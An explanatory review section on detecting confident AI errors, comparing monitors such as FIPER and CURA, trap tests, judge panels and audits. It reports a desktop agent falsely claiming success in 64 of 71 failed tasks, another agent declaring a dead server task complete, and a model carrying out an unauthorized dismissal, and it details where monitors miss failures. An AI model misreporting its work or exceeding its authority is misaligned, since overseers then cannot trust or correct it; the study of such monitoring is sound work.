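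Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, raises the related objection that the study's method can't detect when a model passes its checks and behaves consistently while its outputs match reality less and less. That is true where nobody knows the right answer, but where correct answers are available, the method would measure the growing gap as bias. Her main example, early recalls of AI medical devices, shows that testing before approval was inadequate, but not that the devices had drifted. Kinne also founded a company with a method for detecting such drift, so she has an interest in the problem being widespread.

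The cases include both consistent and inconsistent errors. GPT-5.5 carried out the unauthorized dismissal in every attempt that the researchers examined, while Claude 4.1 Opus made both kinds of error on the medical questions that most physicians missed. Most of these tests can't show how common each kind of error usually is, because researchers built them to provoke a particular wrong answer. The terminal tasks have the opposite bias for GPT-5.5, toward inconsistent errors, because the selection tended to exclude tasks it would get wrong every time.

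## How such errors are detected

When a policy makes the same wrong choice every time, with high confidence and an orderly log, an observer has little sign of the error. A detection method can still catch it by using information from outside the confidence figure and the log, such as a known correct answer or a direct check of the result. Methods that look for hesitation or odd behaviour are mostly useful for other errors.

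### Pairs of test cases

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one simulated task, a robot arm has to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

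To build a similar pair for the lamp shop, a tester would start with a message that the program handles correctly, such as a complaint about a cracked base. The trap adds one fact that changes the right action, such as that the lamp gave the customer a shock. Everything else stays the same, so the tester can attribute a different result to that fact. Someone who hasn't seen the program's answer then confirms that the right action has changed and that the program can take it. A third version adds a harmless fact, such as the day the lamp arrived, and should get the usual reply. Without this version, a program that hands every unusual message to a person would pass the test.

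The confirmation matters because benchmark designers make mistakes too. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) found that LIBERO-PRO's software took the instruction from a file name that stayed the same when the task changed. A test program that used this instruction would give the robot the old task but score it on the new one. In an independent re-run, the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$, a leading policy, rose from 4% to 26% on changed tasks once it received the new instruction. Those figures come from an online discussion thread, and Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which published scores have the fault. In another LIBERO-PRO test, which moves the target by 35 cm, half of the trials were impossible, often because the target started out of the robot's reach.

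Bad test files don't explain all of these errors. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) named a new target in both the instruction and the grading, the policies still went for the original object in nearly every run.

### What a pass does not prove

A policy can pass a test for the wrong reason. OpenVLA, an open robot policy, nearly always succeeds when LIBERO-PRO rephrases its instructions. This does not show that OpenVLA understands them, because a policy that ignores instructions will pass every rephrasing test. To check for understanding, the tester also needs instructions that call for a different action.

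Singh and Kanjilal separated the two kinds of change. The overall score in the table also includes changes to the surroundings.

| Policy | Overall | Appearance or wording changed | Positions or task changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 52% | 95% | 0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 53% | 96% | 11% |
| RageVLA | 72% | 83% | 55% |

OpenVLA scored 52% overall but never succeeded in one group of cases. The instruction fault may have lowered some scores for changed tasks, but it doesn't affect the position tests, where OpenVLA also scored zero. RageVLA's scores are self-reported and come from one training run, tested only in simulation. Its training also included scenes with rearranged objects, so tests with moved objects differed less from its training data.

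The researchers then tested whether RageVLA acts on the object positions it receives or replays a memorized path. One part of the system lists the objects and their positions, and another part chooses the movements. When the researchers swapped the positions in the list but left the camera images correct, success fell to 21.5%, which shows that the policy follows the list when it has one. Deleting the list had not revealed this dependence, because the images contain similar information and success stayed at 96.5% in the original layouts.

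The number of test cases also limits what a pass can prove. A policy that passes 100 independent traps could still fail about 3% of traps of that kind, because at that failure rate it would pass all 100 about 5% of the time. Passing is even weaker evidence about kinds of traps that nobody thought to test.

A deliberate search can find some of these errors, as training opponents to beat KataGo did, but it doesn't show how often they occur in normal use. A search that finds none may have stopped too soon. For example, one patched version of KataGo looked safe until researchers trained its opponent further.

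### Confidence and repeated answers

A rule that refers low-confidence decisions to a person misses every confident error, as in the earlier example of 1,000 decisions at 95% confidence. Retraining the confidence score might help. *CalVLA* (2026) trained a robot policy's confidence on whether its tasks succeeded, and the resulting score distinguished failures better than several untrained versions did. But it was not clearly better than a simple linear readout, and the robot completed fewer tasks on average.

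Another common check is whether a language model repeats its answer when asked again. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that this check misses. They asked each question 15 more times and called an error *self-consistent* if every answer meant the same as the first. In two families of models, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

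The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. A coin toss would score 0.5. The ranges cover four models on two sets of questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's rating of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
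| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier using the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal state | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree was bound to do badly on self-consistent errors. It sometimes did worse than chance, because some correct answers vary in meaning and so were rated more likely to be wrong than the errors were. The classifiers did much better, but they need training on answers already labelled right or wrong, and they did worse on a set of questions they hadn't trained on. All four models are at least a year old.

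### FIPER's two warning signs

A monitor can also check whether a policy's surroundings are unusual. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that combines such a check with a measure of how uncertain the robot's next movements are.

For the first check, FIPER uses two small neural networks. One has random settings that never change, and the other learns to copy its output on successful runs. The copy is close when the robot sees something similar to those runs and usually worse when it sees something new. The difference between the two outputs is the novelty score.

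For the second check, FIPER samples many possible sequences of movements from the policy for the same moment and measures their entropy, or how disorderly they are. Entropy stays low if the sequences form a few tight clusters. The distance between sequences would be misleading, because when a robot can pick up either of two blocks, the policy may generate two very different but equally good movements.

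The detector adds up each of its two scores over recent moments, so one odd image is unlikely to cause an alarm. It raises an alarm only if both totals pass their thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated and two real robot tasks, and compared this rule with one that requires only a single warning sign.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
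| Both signs | Varies during the run, no guarantee | 91% | 35% |
| Both signs | Varies during the run, guaranteed | 72% | 16% |
| Both signs | Constant, guaranteed | 59% | 13% |
| Either sign | Constant, guaranteed for each sign | 93% | 57% |
| Either sign | Varies during the run, no guarantee | 100% | 95% |

The version that achieved the headline 91% also flagged about a third of the successful runs. The figure also depends on the kinds of failure tested. Römer and colleagues provoked failures by changing block sizes, target positions and the way a rope lay, and most of these changes evidently made the robot's proposed movements disorderly.

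FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores are high. It cannot catch a confident wrong movement, even in an unfamiliar scene, because its second score stays low when the proposed movements agree. If every proposed movement had led to the alphabet soup, FIPER would have raised no alarm, but nobody has measured the proposals in that case. A rule that needs only one high score might catch this error if the novelty score were high, but the soup was probably a familiar object in a familiar place, and this rule also flags at least half of the successful runs.

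Other robot monitors look for failures in which the robot behaves consistently. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes runs in which each planned sequence of movements closely resembles the next although the robot keeps failing at the task, so consistency isn't evidence of success. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two scores. One was often better than the other at detecting endless retries and "default" actions that did not fit the situation, but only the combination was reliable across tasks. Detectors can also be trained directly on examples of failure, but *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that such examples are costly and sometimes dangerous to collect, and may not cover failures under new conditions.

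### A threshold from 19 successful runs

FIPER's guaranteed thresholds come from *conformal prediction*, a method that sets a limit on false alarms using only successful runs. Suppose a robot has completed a task 19 times, and the highest alarm score in each run lies somewhere between 2.1 and 7.4. The owner wants to flag at most 5% of future successes. With $n$ runs and a limit of $\delta$, the threshold is the score at position $k$ when the scores are in ascending order:

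$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.95 \rceil = 19$$

The threshold is therefore the highest score, 7.4. If the next successful run is of the same kind as the first 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has a 1/20, or 5%, chance of ranking highest and so causing a false alarm.

Eighteen runs would not be enough for a 5% limit, since the next successful run would have a 1/19 (5.3%) chance of scoring higher than all of them. With 99 runs, the threshold would be the fifth-highest score, so one unusual successful run would affect it less. Römer and colleagues used only ten successful runs for each real robot task, so this simple rule can't guarantee a limit below 1/11 (9.1%) there.

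The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs the owner might have collected. A set that happens to have no high scores gives a threshold that is too low. About one set in seven will give a real false-alarm rate above 10%, because the chance that none of the 19 runs is among the top 10% of possible scores is $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%.

The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raises an alarm would meet any limit. It does not cover missed failures. For example, a run with a score of 3 passes even if the robot confidently puts a cup on the wrong shelf.

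The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%, yet their guaranteed thresholds flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs. The tests included deliberately altered scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also used the same successful runs to train the novelty score and set the thresholds, although the proof requires separate runs for each.

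### Behaviour and self-report in computer agents

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for agents that operate a desktop computer. Their main agent, based on the model Qwen3.7-plus, attempted 361 office and computer tasks and failed 71. In 64 of those failures, it ended by claiming success. It had a command for reporting failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

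CURA ignores these claims and uses what the agent does. At each step it combines six signals, such as phrases like "not working", unusual step durations, unexpected changes on the screen and the amount of text produced, into a score $S_t$. It accumulates the evidence in a running total:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

At one setting, the alarm goes off when the total reaches 16.97. If every step scores 2.5, the total rises by 2 each time and triggers the alarm at the ninth step. If the agent finishes after five such steps, the total reaches only 10 and the alarm does not go off.

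That setting had a guaranteed false-alarm limit of 10%. It caught 42% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and flagged 6.6% of the successes. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, 22% in the browser, and none in the media player or in documents, where the agent tended to fail quickly and then report that it had finished. These quick failures most resemble routine-looking errors. In most of the other failures, the agent mentioned some difficulty in its reasoning, although it often did so in successful runs too.

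Another limit appeared in a document task, where the agent carried out its plan correctly but the plan assumed the wrong formatting style and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When the researchers supplied the right content, the same agent scored 0.99. The agent's behaviour did not distinguish the two runs, because the mistake was in the plan's assumption about what the task required.

Kumar and colleagues also ran the tasks with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller and weaker agent. It often failed by looping, returning to the same screens and repeating its actions. Some of the Qwen agent's failed runs also contained loops, but repetition was not among the best signs that it had failed. The researchers write that the Qwen agent's trajectories "look clean". The best single sign of failure was that it had produced a lot of text.

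The agents' own reports were less informative. When the lack of a success claim is treated as a warning, the scores calculated from the published counts are 0.51 for the Qwen agent and 0.69 for UI-TARS, on the same scale as the detectors above. The amount of text scored 0.80 and 0.82. The weaker agent declared failure 142 times, so its reports had some value. Two agents aren't enough to show that more capable agents generally admit failure less often.

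Counting text was almost as good as CURA at detecting failures after a run (0.80 against 0.83, not a significant difference), but CURA was better at giving warnings during the run. In a stricter test with false alarms limited to 10%, CURA caught 41% of failures, while an alarm based on text alone caught 34%. CURA's false-alarm rate tripled when the same threshold was used on a version of the agent with a stronger planning model, so a developer who upgrades an agent has to set the threshold again.

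### Checks on the outcome

An outcome check tests the result instead of the policy's confidence or behaviour. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a server program, confirmed during its session that the server responded, and declared the task complete. The server shut down when the session ended, so the benchmark's test found nothing running.

Agarwal and Jain studied failures like this one and wrote reminders for the moments that had preceded them. If an agent had started a server and was about to finish, for example, it received an instruction to restart the server independently of its session and test it again with a later command. On 14 tasks that the reminders covered, with two attempts each, the results were:

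| What the agent received | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 39% |
| Generic text at the same moments | 36% |
| "Verify your work" on every task | 39% |
| "Reconsider your solution" on every task | 43% |
| The specific reminder | 61% |

General requests to check again made little difference, which suggests that the agents needed to be told what to check. But the sample is small, and the main comparison of specific with generic text narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.061$). Both researchers work for the company Failproof AI. They derived the reminders from failures on the same benchmark, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

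An outcome check can detect confident errors if someone has specified the right outcome. For example, a program can easily confirm that a replacement lamp has left the warehouse, but it can confirm that a nursery school received a warning only if someone has already recognized that the warning was necessary.

### Models that share mistakes

If nobody has specified the right outcome, a company might use a second model to check the first. This catches an error only if the second model doesn't make the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Models used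 as judges also overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself.

Statisticians express this overlap as an *effective number* of independent judges. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, then

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the roughly 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one question. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the accurate frontier models, including those from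 different companies.

Each additional judge therefore helps less than the one before. At a correlation of 0.391, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

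Tan and colleagues reported a more encouraging result. When one model made a self-consistent error, a larger model from another family consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. This is compatible with the 60% agreement, which counts only questions that both models get wrong. If the second model is wrong on 16 of every 100 questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of those 16, the overlap is also 9.6%. The second model could then expose many of the first's errors, though it would raise false alarms whenever it was wrong and the first was right.

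The choice of second model thus matters more than the number of models. The 14 systems that failed in the same 141 situations would have been poor checks on one another there. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends measuring shared mistakes on a small set of questions with trusted answers before relying on a panel. When a panel accepts a claim that its members are likely to misjudge together, *JuryProbe* (2026) sends the claim to be checked against evidence.

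### Audits of logged successes

Companies usually investigate the cases that went visibly wrong. Confident errors with tidy logs are among the cases marked as successes, so an auditor has to sample those too. In the tests of the Qwen agent, the benchmark checked the result of every task, so every claim of success was audited. Of the agent's 331 claims of success, 64 (19%) were false. A random audit of 50 of the 331 claims would have found about ten false ones.

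Finding rarer errors takes much larger samples. If a policy makes a certain error in one of every 1,200 cases, a random audit of 100 cases has an 8% chance of including one. A 95% chance requires about 3,600 cases. Sampling more heavily where errors are likely is more efficient. When the Qwen agent claimed success within ten steps, it was right 88% of the time, but after more than 50 steps it was right 41% of the time. An audit of 100 success claims from long runs would therefore find about 59 false ones, compared with about 12 in 100 from short runs.

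An audit of long runs alone would miss inconspicuous failures in short runs and overstate the agent's overall error rate. Part of the sample should therefore be random, with the results weighted by each group's share of all claims. If 90% of claims came from short runs, with a 12% error rate, and 10% came from long runs, with a 59% error rate, the overall estimate would be 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 59%, or 16.7%.

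The auditor also has to examine the result, since rereading an orderly log often leads to the same conclusion. In the lamp case, this would mean calling the customer. It helps if the auditor was trained differently from the people or models that made the decision, which the Davis-Besse report's main author was not.

### Near misses in high-reliability organisations

An organisation can learn from harmless errors before a harmful one occurs. In AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich describes studies of *high-reliability organisations*, which run dangerous systems with very few errors. These organisations investigate near misses as well as accidents and encourage people to report every mistake. If the reports stop, they take this as a sign that people are not looking hard enough.

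These organisations also share news of a near miss widely rather than through a fixed channel, hoping it reaches someone with the right knowledge. Under such a system, Dunn's warning about emergency cooling might have reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The organisations also seek several explanations for an unusual event, employ people with different backgrounds, and have a small group monitor whether the system's behaviour makes sense. Anyone may halt operations, and Dietterich proposes giving AI systems that power too.

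Near-miss reporting catches routine-looking errors only if someone outside the policy notices them. When a driverless Waymo car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, for example, there is no driver to report the near miss.

The essay contains no figures on how much these practices reduce accidents. The researchers he cites chose organisations because they already had low error rates, so their work doesn't show whether accident-prone organisations do the same things. The practices are sensible, but this is weak evidence of how well they work.

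### Handing cases to people

Most monitors are useful only if someone or something responds to the alarm. When Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks with CURA, alarms on 38 brought in a stronger model to correct the agent, and 23 tasks succeeded. When the stronger model was the planner for all 70, 23 also succeeded. The researchers didn't test interventions at random moments, so it is unclear how much the timing of the alarms contributed.

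The monitor also raised false alarms on 46 runs that had originally succeeded, and eight of those tasks failed when the researchers reran them with the same procedure. As a result, the number of solved tasks rose by 15, from 290 to 305, rather than by 23. In a separate calculation with a stricter alarm, stopping the agent at each alarm reduced the share of solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. If leaving a task unfinished is a serious problem, an alarm needs a better response than stopping the agent.

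The share of alarms that are false depends on how common failures are. At the setting that caught 42% of failures and flagged 6.6% of successes, about 30 of CURA's 49 alarms were real, because the agent failed a fifth of its tasks. If an agent failed only 1% of 10,000 tasks, the same rates would produce 42 real alarms and about 650 false ones. About 94% of the alarms would then be false, and a reviewer might soon stop reading them carefully.

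Dietterich gives a similar example from policing. At 15 public events, face recognition helped the South Wales police catch 234 people with outstanding warrants, but 2,451 of its alarms (91.3%) were false. He thinks a police force could manage this by having people carefully check every alarm. But he argues against relying on face recognition when an officer with a body camera is confronting someone believed to be armed, because the officer has no time for such a check.

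A reviewer needs enough time, evidence beyond the policy's own summary, and the authority to stop the action. The policy must also have a safe fallback to use until the reviewer answers. A Waymo remote assistant in Austin gave the wrong answer, and in San Francisco Waymo had too few assistants to answer promptly. Even a well-staffed team can't help when a confident policy doesn't request a review and no separate monitor requests one.

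### Methods compared

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and trap pairs | Confident errors of a kind the tester foresaw | Unforeseen kinds | Zhou and colleagues: scores above 90% fell to near zero for several policies when objects moved |
| Deliberate search | Rare errors that ordinary use hardly reveals | Errors the search doesn't reach, and how common any of them are | Trained opponents beat KataGo again after it was patched |
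| Scores by subgroup | Weak groups behind a good average | Groups that nobody has marked | Singh and Kanjilal: 52% overall, 0% with positions or task changed |
| Confidence threshold | Hesitant errors | Confident errors | *CalVLA*: better separation of failures, but fewer tasks completed |
| Repeated answers | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat | Tan and colleagues: no better than chance on self-consistent errors |
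| Novelty with uncertain actions | Disorderly failures in unusual scenes | Steady wrong movements | Römer and colleagues: 59–91% of failures caught, 13–35% of successes flagged |
| A second model | Errors the second model doesn't share | Shared errors | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*: nine judges worth about two |
| Behavioural alarm | Long, struggling runs | Quick failures and mistaken beliefs | Kumar and colleagues: 42% of failures caught, 6.6% of successes flagged |
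| Outcome check | Wrong results, whatever the confidence | Requirements that nobody specified | Agarwal and Jain: specific reminders to check raised success from 39% to 61% |
| Audit of logged successes | Confident errors, after the event | Rare errors, unless the sample is large or well chosen | Kumar and colleagues: 64 of 331 success claims were false |
| Near-miss reporting | Harmless errors that someone noticed | Errors that nobody noticed | AIhub: a description of good practice, without outcome data |
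| Escalation | Errors in the cases that reach a reviewer | Cases without an alarm, and reviewers' own mistakes | Kumar and colleagues: 23 of 70 failures rescued, with a model as the reviewer |
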